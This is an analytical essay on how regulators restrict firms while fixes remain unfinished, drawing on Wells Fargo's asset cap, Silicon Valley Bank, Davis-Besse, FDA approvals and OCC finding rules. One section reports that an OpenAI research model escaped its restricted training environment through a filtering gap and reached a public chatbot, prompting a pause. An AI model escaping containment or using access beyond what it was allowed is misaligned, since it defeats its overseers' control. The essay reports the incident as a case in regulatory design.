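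In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial to be under way if the company has begun to enrol patients, the trial has a target completion date consistent with diligent work, and the company's progress and plans give the agency enough assurance that it will finish on time. Requiring enrolment, rather than just a protocol and a budget, is sensible because a company that has enrolled patients has already spent money and has fewer excuses for delay. It also avoids much of the recruitment problem, since patients join before they can get the drug elsewhere.

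### A test for what may stay open

Regulators in these fields use different words, but their better rules depend on the same four questions. How bad is the harm that could occur before the firm finishes? Could anyone undo it? What protects people in the meantime? And will the firm later need an approval that it can't get without closing the item?

| Open item | Possible harm before closure | Reversible? | Interim protection | Later gate |
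|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA Issue | None from radiation, since nobody may build | Yes, the design is still on paper | None needed | Full acceptance, then permission to build |
| Post-start finding | A weakness that grows slowly | Usually | Compensatory measures where needed | None named in the order |
| Nimrod hazard H73 | A fire in flight | No | None that stopped the fire | None |
| Confirmatory drug trial | Patients take a drug that doesn't work | Not for those who lost time or suffered side effects | Early trial results and safety monitoring | FDA may withdraw approval |

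A good answer to one question can make up for a poor answer to another, within limits. GDA Issues can be very serious because the later gate protects people from harm. A post-start finding has no such gate, so it should be unable to cause much harm. If the possible harm is both severe and irreversible, the interim protection must already work when the regulator gives permission.

Giving permission before fixes are finished can make it harder for the regulator to refuse later, as well as risking irreversible harm to victims. If ONR allowed construction with GDA Issues open, it could still order changes later, but each month of building would make those changes more expensive and the argument against them stronger. A drug company that has built up a market for an unproven drug will have patients and doctors on its side when the FDA tries to withdraw the drug. A regulator should therefore estimate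 how hard it will be to say no at the later gate.

It matters what happens at that gate if nobody acts, because a promise is much safer to accept when the permission ends automatically if the firm breaks it. An AP1000 with open issues could not be built until ONR acted. The defence contractor with conditional status, described earlier, loses that status after 180 days unless an assessment confirms that it has met the remaining requirements. A drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until the FDA takes it off the market. In the first two cases, delay hurts the firm, which has to persuade the regulator. In the third, the regulator has to build a case against the firm.

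The strongest objection to applying the test strictly comes from patients. Someone with an untreatable cancer may reasonably accept a drug that fails the test on severity and reversibility, because the harm from waiting is also severe and irreversible. The regulator has to compare the risk of the unfinished work with the harm from refusing permission, and the people who bear that risk should be the ones whom refusal would harm. A patient who takes an unproven drug at least stands to gain from it. The crew of the Nimrod were not consulted about the decision to leave H73 open and gained nothing from it.

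Suppose the vial company has replaced its ventilation and now asks to open a second filling room, but two things are unfinished. The alarm that detects particles in the air isn't connected, and the maintenance software doesn't yet remind staff to change the filters, which are first due in twelve months. Without the alarm, the company could contaminate thousands of vials before anyone noticed, and a hospital can't take back an injection. The inspector should not let the company ship vials from that room on a promise to connect the alarm. The inspector could, however, let the company fill vials and keep them in its warehouse until the alarm is working and those batches have tested clean, because the company can still destroy bad vials there.

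The filter reminder software can wait, because no filter will need changing for a year and a manager can put the date in a calendar today. But the inspector should make the permission to ship expire after six months unless the company has shown that the software works, so that the company has to come back before the first filter is due.

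## Limits on the firm while the work is unfinished

If the vial company can't ship from its new filling room until the particle alarm works, it loses sales every day the alarm is unfinished. Its managers therefore have a reason to hurry, and the inspector doesn't have to sue them or chase them for updates. This kind of restriction applies at once and ends only when the firm proves the work is finished.

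A fine for lateness is weaker, because the regulator can impose it only after the deadline, when the harm may already have happened. A restriction with a fixed end date is also weaker, because the firm can wait for it to run out. The regulator, not the firm, also has to decide whether the proof is good enough, because a firm that can release itself will tend to do so early.

### How much each restriction prevents

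Suppose that on 1 March the vial company was about to raise its output from 200,000 vials a month to 300,000, and that the plant is outside the United States but sells half its vials there. Without the lamp inspection, 10 in every 10,000 vials are bad. The table shows what different restrictions would do in the seven months before the new ventilation is due.

| Restriction | Bad vials sold in seven months | Sales lost each month |
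|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | None |
| Growth cap at 200,000 vials a month | 1,400 | 100,000 vials |
| US import ban | 1,050, all in other countries | 150,000 vials |
| Output cut to 100,000 vials a month | 700 | 200,000 vials |
| Halt | 0 | 300,000 vials |

In this example, the restrictions that prevent more harm also give the company more reason to finish, but that isn't always so. A growth cap puts no pressure on a company that had no plans to grow, and a halted company may run out of money to pay its contractor. An import ban protects patients only in the country that imposes it, and the company may sell the vials elsewhere. The FDA's 2008 import alert on Ranbaxy, for example, did not stop the two Indian plants from supplying other markets. A halt also deprives hospitals of about 299,700 good vials a month.

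### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In September 2016, regulators fined Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, because its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. Other abuses soon came to light, including illegal repossession of service members' cars and charges for car insurance that customers didn't need. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Federal Reserve's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), says the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks, so a limit on growth fit the problem. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans.

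The text of the order, Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), lists what had to happen before the cap could end:

1. The bank had to submit two written plans within 60 days, one to improve the board's oversight and one to improve how it managed compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from failures by staff, systems or processes).
2. The Federal Reserve had to tell the bank in writing that the plans were acceptable.
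3. The bank had to adopt the plans and carry them out.
4. Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve had to review the improvements, and the Federal Reserve had to be satisfied with that review.
5. The Federal Reserve had to confirm in writing that the bank had met all these conditions.

The outside review was due by 30 September 2018, but the cap had no end date. Once the improvements had become part of the bank's normal business, the order required a second outside review to assess whether they worked and would last. The cap could end without this second review but the order as a whole could not, so the Federal Reserve kept some control over the bank until the review was done.

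Executives at first expected to satisfy the conditions by the end of 2018, according to Banking Dive. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes how the Federal Reserve responded to their first plans, which they sent on 3 April. Federal Reserve staff had been meeting the bank every week to explain what the plans should contain, but replied in May that the plans were too "materially incomplete" to evaluate.

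After two extensions, the bank sent new plans on 31 October. The Federal Reserve rejected these too in a letter of 11 March 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" and incorrect progress indicators, and warned that a third failure could lead to further action. The next day the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress that the bank had made the improvements to board oversight that the Federal Reserve wanted. He announced his departure two weeks later.

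The House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff disagreed with the Democrats about whether the bank was too big to manage, but agreed with them about its plans. The Republicans' report, *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), describes the bank's submissions to regulators as frequently late, incomplete or both, and typically "a plan for a plan". The cap would have lasted two months if it had ended when the bank filed its plans.

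Bloomberg reported in February 2021 that the Federal Reserve had accepted the bank's plans, so the bank had taken three years to produce acceptable plans. It took another four to carry them out and pass the outside review. On 3 June 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that the bank had met the conditions and was free to grow. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue. House Financial Services Committee Democrats published a letter calling the decision "unwarranted" and urging the Federal Reserve to reverse it immediately.

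The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* ended the cap and left the rest of the 2018 order in force. For the next nine months the bank could grow, but it still had to show that its improvements worked. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole order on 5 March 2026, after the bank had completed both outside reviews.

### What the cap cost, and what it achieved

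Any estimate of what the cap cost Wells Fargo depends on how much the bank would otherwise have grown. In 2020, Banking Dive reported an estimate of $4 billion in missed profits, which assumed that the bank's assets would have grown at the industry's average rate and excluded its spending on repairs. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) reported that the cost had passed $36 billion by one measure as of February 2025. Wells Fargo's assets barely changed while the cap was in force, whereas those of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to the Risk.net analysis *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

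The $36 billion works out at about $5 billion a year. Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, said the bank had spent $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on resolving regulatory issues, according to The Daily Upside's *Unchained Wells Fargo heads into 2026 with fresh momentum*. On these figures, the cap cost the bank at least twice as much as the repairs, even with work on other regulators' orders included, which gave it a strong financial reason to finish.

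The cap put much less pressure on Wells Fargo at first. The bank's assets fell to about $1.9 trillion in 2018, so the cap hardly limited it when its managers sent in those poor plans. The cap became expensive as rivals grew, and especially when customers' deposits surged during the pandemic. The weak early pressure may help explain why the bank was slow to take the work seriously, although Scharf's arrival explains the later improvement at least as well. A growth cap is therefore a poor choice for a regulator who needs a fix within months.

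The cap also did little for the bank's existing customers, who still depended on its old controls. The Democratic staff concluded in 2020 that the bank was continuing to abuse consumers, and that some of its leaders were more interested in getting the cap lifted than in fixing the weaknesses behind it. The outside reviews gave some protection against this, because the bank couldn't get the cap lifted just by appearing to work on the problems.

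### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published seven weeks later. Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, led the review.

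The bank's assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals), and in May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. None of these findings limited what the bank could do while they were unresolved.

Supervisors lowered the bank's management rating in the summer of 2022, which brought legal limits on growth through acquisitions. But the bank had grown mainly by taking in deposits, so these limits had little effect. Staff also began drafting an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its weaknesses. They were still working on it when the bank failed about seven months later.

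Barr's review put the main blame on the bank's managers and board. It also found that supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew, and hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. It attributed part of this to looser rules and less assertive supervision in the preceding years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to escalate.

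Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was one board member's work and that the others had no chance to contribute. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, argued in *A Failure of (Self-) Examination* (2023) that examiners had concentrated on governance and procedures and neglected the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. If that is right, the bank could have closed most of the 31 findings and still failed. The institute has an interest in lighter supervision, but the Federal Reserve's review partly supports its argument. Examiners noticed problems in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a finding until November 2022.

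In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang and colleagues found that about 10% of US banks had larger unrecognised losses from rising interest rates than the bank did, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit have a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. This suggests that the danger came from the bank's losses combined with its unusually heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, most of which it had taken in during its rapid growth.

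A growth cap might have kept the bank smaller, but only if the Federal Reserve had imposed it by early 2021. By the time examiners issued the liquidity findings, the bank had almost stopped growing, and its assets were still about $212 billion at the end of 2022. The review is probably right that supervisors should have pushed harder in 2022, but pushing harder on open findings would not have slowed the earlier growth, because examiners hadn't yet issued the most important ones. Supervisors would have done better with a limit triggered by rapid growth, so that a bank whose assets had doubled had to show that its controls had kept up before it grew further.

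### Davis-Besse and the missing seven weeks

Regulators can also agree to a restriction so mild that it hardly affects the firm. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks around nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out and release the water that cools the core. That August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked plants at high risk of such cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting.

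FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep the plant running until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close it by 31 December but never issued the order. Instead, they agreed to let the plant run until 16 February with compensatory measures. To slow any cracking, FirstEnergy lowered the temperature of the reactor's cooling water from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. It also kept backup safety equipment available and assigned an operator to help respond to a leak. The staff judged that the extra risk from waiting seven weeks was acceptable.

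When workers finally inspected the lid, they found cracked nozzles and a hole the size of an American football. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The compensatory measures were designed for cracks. Lowering the temperature by seven degrees did not protect a lid that acid had almost eaten through, and the operators couldn't plan for a hole they didn't know about. If nobody has inspected a part yet, a reviewer should give little credit to measures that assume it has a particular fault. The best restriction may then be to stop operating until the part has been inspected.

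In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision was driven largely by a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The inspector general also found that the agency appeared to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the claim that money had come before safety. The staff had estimated the risk, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the estimate was flawed.

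FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC's staff. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case, and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about past inspections of the lid. A rule that the plant must close unless someone inspected the lid would have worked even if the company lied. The earlier agreement left the staff to prove that the reactor was dangerous, even though FirstEnergy controlled most of the evidence.

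### Two AI companies restrict themselves

No regulator ordered the two best-known holds on AI development in 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of internet address requests. The model reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its newest models, and any internal use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the company's service for developers kept running as normal. It also reports that OpenAI would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

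This was OpenAI's second pause in about three months. The first, in August, followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

OpenAI said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Three days earlier, the company had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement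 learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Anthropic's hold is still in force. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

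Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to recover some but far from all of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. An outsider with access to the company could check this reassignment more easily than a general promise to be careful.

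The two holds prevent different kinds of harm. OpenAI's pause was a halt, since a model can't escape from a training run while the run is stopped. Anthropic's delay is closer to a growth cap, because the company won't yet add a more capable model, but thieves can still try to steal its existing ones. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company has separately postponed the release of some new models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and has limited its own employees' use of one model while it tests that model further.

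Each company decides when its hold ends. OpenAI chose to resume when it was "confident", and Anthropic will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. An outsider can't use either standard to tell whether a hold ended too soon. Wells Fargo's executives expected to finish in 2018, but the Federal Reserve was not satisfied until 2025. An AI company's managers may well judge their own work better, but they are under similar commercial pressure. Anthropic could strengthen its delay by naming the security measures it needs before training starts and having an outside evaluator confirm them.

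Competition also keeps self-imposed holds short. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors, although other news may have affected the price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

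The same essay proposes laws that would apply to every leading developer. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers to block the training or release of new models until matching safeguards exist, because that would give companies a reason to build safer technology. Amodei suggests that a federal AI centre could decide when a pause is warranted. As in the Wells Fargo arrangement, a public body would judge the proof. A company that paused would not fall behind rivals under the same rules.

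### Harm to customers, and restrictions that last too long

Restrictions can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious faults at a plant in India owned by Intas, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in the United States. The company stopped production, which could protect patients from badly made drugs but also cut their supply. By the following spring, many American cancer centres were short of cisplatin. The FDA eventually arranged imports from a Chinese manufacturer.

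Customers suffer less if they can go elsewhere. Wells Fargo's rivals could easily absorb the deposits and loans it couldn't take on, which is one reason a cap on a single bank can last for years without much public complaint. If the vial company is the only supplier of its drug, the inspector needs to find a replacement before ordering a halt.

Regulators can also make exceptions for urgent needs. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exceed its cap to make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, but required it to pass on the benefits to the Treasury or to non-profit organisations. The exception therefore did not weaken the bank's reason to finish its fixes. When the FDA blocked Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, it exempted an antiviral drug, ganciclovir capsules, because Ranbaxy was the only US supplier.

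The complaint that restrictions outlast their purpose is harder to answer. Banking Dive quoted a critic who said in 2020 that after two and a half years the Wells Fargo cap was beginning to look "very draconian", but the bank had not yet produced acceptable plans, so the cap still served its purpose. The complaint is stronger when applied to the last stage. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the bank had submitted its outside review, and the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until the following summer. A regulator needs time to check such a review, but a long wait gives firms less reason to finish early, as with the FDA's slow close-outs.

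The regulator can shorten the wait without setting an end date. It can promise to decide within a set time after the firm submits its evidence, and to explain what is missing if it says no. It can also lift restrictions in stages, as the Federal Reserve did when it lifted its limit on Wells Fargo's growth but kept the rest of the order.

For the vial company, the inspector could combine a cut in output with the lamp inspection. If the plant made 100,000 vials a month and 4 in every 10,000 were still bad, it would sell 40 bad vials a month, compared with 200 before the inspection. Hospitals would still get about half their usual supply. The inspector could allow full output once the new ventilation is running and air samples have met the target for a month. The inspector could also promise to review those samples within two weeks of receiving them.

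## How bank supervisors close a finding and respond to missed dates

The inspector at the vial company wanted a month of clean air samples before allowing full output. US bank supervisors used to do much the same, keeping a finding open until the bank had shown that its correction would last. The Federal Reserve and the OCC now tell examiners to close a finding once the correction works, without waiting to see whether it lasts.

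### From the finding to the plan

Suppose a national bank takes most of its $10 billion in deposits from a few hundred businesses. OCC examiners discover that it has no minimum for the cash and government bonds it holds to meet withdrawals. On 1 February the agency sends the board a letter containing an MRA. Under OCC policy the letter must cover five things, known as the Five Cs:

- the concern, here the missing minimum;
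- its cause, perhaps that the treasurer who looks after the cash reports to the head of lending;
- the consequence of doing nothing, which is that the bank may be unable to pay its depositors in a run;
- the corrective action, which is to set a minimum and enforce it;
- the managers' commitment, with a date and a name.

Each MRA covers only one concern, so a bank can't hide a hard repair among easy ones. Examiners may not write "we recommend" or "the board should", because these phrases make the work sound optional.

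If the managers can't say during the examination what they will do, they have until 3 March, 30 days after receiving the letter, to do so. In 2014 the OCC expected a board-approved plan, but it now lets a simple community bank do without a formal one. The Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance requires the board to answer every finding in writing. It also separates MRAs, which a bank may correct over a reasonable period, from matters requiring *immediate* attention (MRIAs), which are more serious and urgent. If a bank neglects an MRA, examiners can turn it into an MRIA.

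The supervisor then has to reply. OCC examiners tell the bank whether its planned actions would reasonably reduce the risk. This can save months if, for example, the managers have offered a monthly report on the bank's cash without setting a minimum it must hold. The finding stays open even if the reply is favourable.

### From the plan to closure

The managers promise that from 30 September at the latest, the bank will always hold cash and government bonds worth at least 20% of its deposits. If its holdings fall below that level, it will stop making new loans until they recover. Examiners normally check progress every quarter against the bank's own milestones. If the software that calculates the ratio is late, the bank can ask for more time, but it must ask in writing before the due date. The official who grants the extension has to record why and consider the risk the delay creates for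 the bank and the deposit insurance fund.

By the due date, the board has approved the rule, the software works and the lending staff have their instructions. Someone must then verify that these changes exist and validate that they work. The OCC uses four labels for the later stages and has changed the meaning of three.

| Label | Meaning in 2014 | Meaning in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pending validation | Examiners have verified the correction, but the bank needs more time to show that it lasts | The bank has made the correction, but validation isn't complete |
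| Past due | The bank missed its date, or its correction is ineffective or won't last | The bank missed its date, or its correction is ineffective |
| Escalated | The OCC has moved the uncorrected concern into an enforcement action | The same |
| Closed | The correction works and will last, or the concern no longer applies | The correction works, or the concern no longer applies |

An MRA stays open until the OCC closes it. A concern can stop applying without any repair, for instance if the bank sells the business that caused it.

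The OCC also marks an MRA as a "repeat" if the same problem comes back after closure. Examiners now look back three years for an earlier occurrence, instead of the five years set by the 2014 guidance. A problem that returns after four years would therefore now appear to be new.

### Why supervisors waited for a bad quarter

In the last three months of the year, the bank in the example holds $2.6 billion in cash and government bonds, or 26% of its deposits. The software calculates the ratio every morning, and the ratio never requires the staff to act. An auditor can confirm that the calculation is correct and that the lending staff know the rule, but can't observe them following it.

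The following March, several large customers withdraw a total of $1 billion. The bank now has $1.6 billion against deposits of $9 billion, or about 18%, so the rule requires it to stop lending. But the head of lending has promised $150 million in loans that month to customers who might go to a rival, and asks for an exception until the end of the quarter. If the chief executive agrees, the bank has a written rule that doesn't work as a control. The quiet months before March gave the examiners almost no evidence about whether the chief executive would agree.

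Supervisors have reason to ask for sustained performance before they close a finding. Many controls are easy to follow in good times and hard to follow in bad ones, so a bank's managers can follow them sincerely for months without being tempted to break them. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023) applied the same reasoning to formal orders. Even when a bank had carried out a requirement in good faith, examiners recorded it as "not in compliance" if the bank had not yet had time to prove that the change would last.

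Keeping the finding open longer doesn't always show whether the fix works, though, because a bank might go five years without a serious run on its deposits. Examiners would learn more from a drill. They could ask the bank to act for a day as if the ratio had fallen to 18%, and check whether loan approvals stop. A drill is still a limited test, because the bank doesn't lose any customers during it.

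### The new rules on closure

In the *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve staff on 29 October 2025 to stop repeating validation work that a bank's internal auditors had already done, if the audit function was rated satisfactory. They also told staff not to delay closing a finding to test whether the correction would last, but to monitor that afterwards and hold the bank accountable if the fault returned.

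The April 2026 memo by Guynn and Williams adjusted both instructions. Examiners should first assess the internal auditors' validation and rely on it only if it is satisfactory. They should do their own validation if the bank has no internal audit function, or if that function is ineffective or hasn't validated the correction. If a correction doesn't last, examiners should issue a new finding or take stronger action. The April memo doesn't repeat the instruction to monitor corrections after closure, although someone would have to notice that the fault had returned before examiners could issue a new finding.

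The OCC's policy is similar. Examiners "must substantially rely" on internal audit's validation if internal audit has a satisfactory rating, and must close the MRA once validation is complete. They can't require a bank to add validation to its audit plan just so they can rely on it. If the auditors haven't tested the correction, the examiners must test it themselves.

Under the current policy, the OCC could close the example bank's MRA in November, which would end the quarterly checks on it four months before the withdrawals. Under the 2014 policy, the MRA would probably still have been pending validation in March, and the exception for the head of lending would have made it past due. Today the examiners would have to find out about the exception some other way, show that it meets the standard for an MRA, and agree on new dates with the bank.

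The Federal Reserve began a review of old findings in February 2026. Supervisors closed some because the banks had fixed the faults, but others only because the findings didn't fit the new principles. A fall in the number of open findings this year is therefore weak evidence that banks have become safer. At the end of 2025, the eight largest US banks had 121 open findings, or about 15 each.

### The August 2026 rule

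The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, have changed what examiners can object to. They proposed a joint rule in October 2025 and issued the final version on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) points out that the rule contains the first definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" in any regulation. Such a practice is one of the main legal grounds for ordering a bank to change.

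The rule sets two thresholds. To issue an MRA over an imprudent practice, examiners must show that the practice, if continued, could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. To call the practice unsafe or unsound, they must show that such harm or risk is *likely*. A practice that has already done material harm meets both thresholds. Examiners can also issue MRAs for breaches of banking law, but the agencies intend to do so only for substantive breaches, such as those that form a pattern or involve self-dealing by insiders. What counts as material depends on the bank, and the bar is lower for large and complex banks.

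The OCC and FDIC add in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), their explanation of the rule, that merely failing to correct an MRA is not an unsafe or unsound practice. A missed date alone therefore does not give the OCC this ground for an order. Examiners still have to show that the weakness itself is likely to do material harm.

The rule doesn't specify when examiners must close a finding. Many commenters raised this, but the agencies preferred to address it in guidance. A future head of the OCC could therefore bring back the sustained-performance test by revising a manual, while changing the two thresholds would take another rulemaking. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The OCC has separately proposed a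 rule that would distinguish "substantive" from "technical" violations, according to Independent Banker's *OCC announces additional updates focusing on material risks*.

### Did findings stay open too long?

The agencies say that examiners often kept MRAs open long after banks had finished the work, to see whether the fix would last. This inflated the number of open findings and could distract directors from the remaining problems. One commenter on the rule said that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. The agencies cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on financial risk, and argue that the new standard would have let examiners issue an MRA about the bank's exposure to rising interest rates throughout 2022.

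The Federal Reserve's inspector general also found delays. *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026) examined how staff followed up 15 findings at 13 large US and foreign banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets. Many of the findings came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same subject at several banks at once. For most of these, staff took several months to finish validating the correction after the bank sent its evidence, which the inspector general called untimely.

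The sample is small, and the inspector general's staff chose it by judgment rather than at random. They found that supervisors hadn't finished their review mainly because they were waiting for the next annual horizontal review. The Federal Reserve's guidance set no deadline for its own staff. Adding one could have solved this scheduling problem, and the Federal Reserve could still have asked banks to show that their corrections lasted.

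### Objections to the changes

Some commenters wanted the OCC and FDIC to withdraw the rule. They argued that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that examiners who must point to material financial harm will act too late. Others warned that banks would have an incentive to improve their financial results while neglecting their controls. The agencies answered that the claim about early signs didn't match their experience, and that examiners can still mention weak procedures in a "supervisory observation".

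An observation has little force, however. OCC examiners can't ask for a plan in response to one, track what the bank does about it, or turn it into an MRA solely because the bank ignored it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the Federal Reserve's updated principles on balance favour the banks it supervises.

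Relying on internal auditors is easier to defend. They are in the bank all year and can test far more transactions than a visiting examiner. The Federal Reserve already let examiners rely on them in 2013, but it expected the examiners to read the auditors' working papers and, when necessary, meet the staff who had documented the fix. The danger is that internal auditors work for the bank whose finding they help to close, and in some cases they will also have missed the original fault. Examiners could guard against this by repeating a few of the auditors' tests each year, without telling them in advance which ones.

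An agency can close a finding promptly and still monitor it. It could, for instance, mark the finding "closed, under observation" for a year. The finding would come off the board's list of unfinished work, but an examiner would still be responsible for checking it again, much as FDA inspectors do after a close-out letter. In the example, one question in March about the 20% rule would have been enough.

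### After a missed date

If a bank doesn't correct an MRA, the OCC can move to stronger measures. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the manual in force since 27 August, describes the usual order:

1. The OCC asks the bank to sign a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that normally stays secret.
2. If that fails, or the problem is already serious enough, it seeks a cease-and-desist order. This is public, and a federal court can enforce it.
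3. If the bank breaks the order, the OCC considers fines, action against directors or managers, a more severe order, or going to court. A wilful breach is also a ground for putting the bank into receivership, which means taking it away from its owners.

None of these steps follows automatically from a missed date. The manual tells examiners to use the least intervention reasonably necessary, and says escalation may be unnecessary when managers have a record of correcting faults or have already begun "reasonable and prompt remediation efforts". A bank can therefore avoid an order through its remediation work even after the MRA is past due. The 2023 manual was stricter and set a presumption in favour of formal action when a bank's board and managers had failed to correct earlier findings. The OCC can still take any legally supportable action at any time, and it says it will move faster against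 large or complex banks.

The new manual also makes orders easier to end. In 2023 a bank generally had to comply with every article of an order, unless an article had become outdated or the OCC had moved it into a new action. Now the OCC ends an order once the bank is in "substantial compliance", even if it hasn't met some minor, isolated requirements. This is sensible if the remaining items are minor, since a missing form shouldn't keep a bank that has fixed its problems under an order for another year. But examiners will need to be strict about what they call minor.

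Audits of bank failures suggest that supervisors are more likely to escalate too late than too early. In a 2015 report on earlier banking crises, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that regulators had often identified risky practices early but had not always made banks correct them in time. In 2023, it found the same pattern at Silicon Valley Bank and New York's Signature Bank, which failed two days apart. The FDIC had raised concerns about Signature's liquidity and management for years but did not substantially lower the bank's rating until the day before it failed. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that examiners had missed opportunities to escalate.

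In March 2024 the GAO traced part of the problem to the Federal Reserve's instructions, which often lacked clear, measurable criteria for when examiners should recommend an enforcement action. A team could therefore keep extending a bank's deadlines without breaking any rule. The GAO recommended more specific procedures.

These audits can't show how often supervisors across the banking system escalate. Auditors look hardest at banks that failed, and they may never have reviewed cases where supervisors stepped in early. MRAs and informal agreements are also secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share of missed dates led to further action.

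### The policy on persistent weaknesses

For a few years, the OCC had a published policy for large banks that keep missing their dates. In January 2023 Michael Hsu, then the OCC's acting head, argued in a speech that some banks may be too big to manage. He proposed that regulators move from findings to public orders, then to restrictions on growth or business, and finally to breaking up a bank that still couldn't fix its problems. That May, the OCC put much of this into an appendix to its enforcement manual.

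The appendix applied mainly to the largest and most complex banks. It gave three examples of persistent weaknesses:

- poor overall or management ratings, or several weak assessments of risk management, for more than three years;
- failure to carry out everything in a formal order in a timely manner;
- several enforcement actions within three years.

The OCC then presumed that it should take increasingly severe action, particularly if the bank hadn't made enough progress. It could limit the bank's growth, activities or dividends, or make it hold more capital or invest more in the failing part of its operations. If these measures didn't work, the OCC would consider making the bank shrink, sell businesses or leave some markets.

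The policy is no longer in force. The OCC (2026) deleted the appendix when it issued the new manual on 27 August, a little over three years after adopting the policy. The agency keeps its legal powers, so it could still put a growth limit in an order. But it has dropped the presumption that gave a bank's directors advance notice that the consequences of delay would grow steadily more severe.
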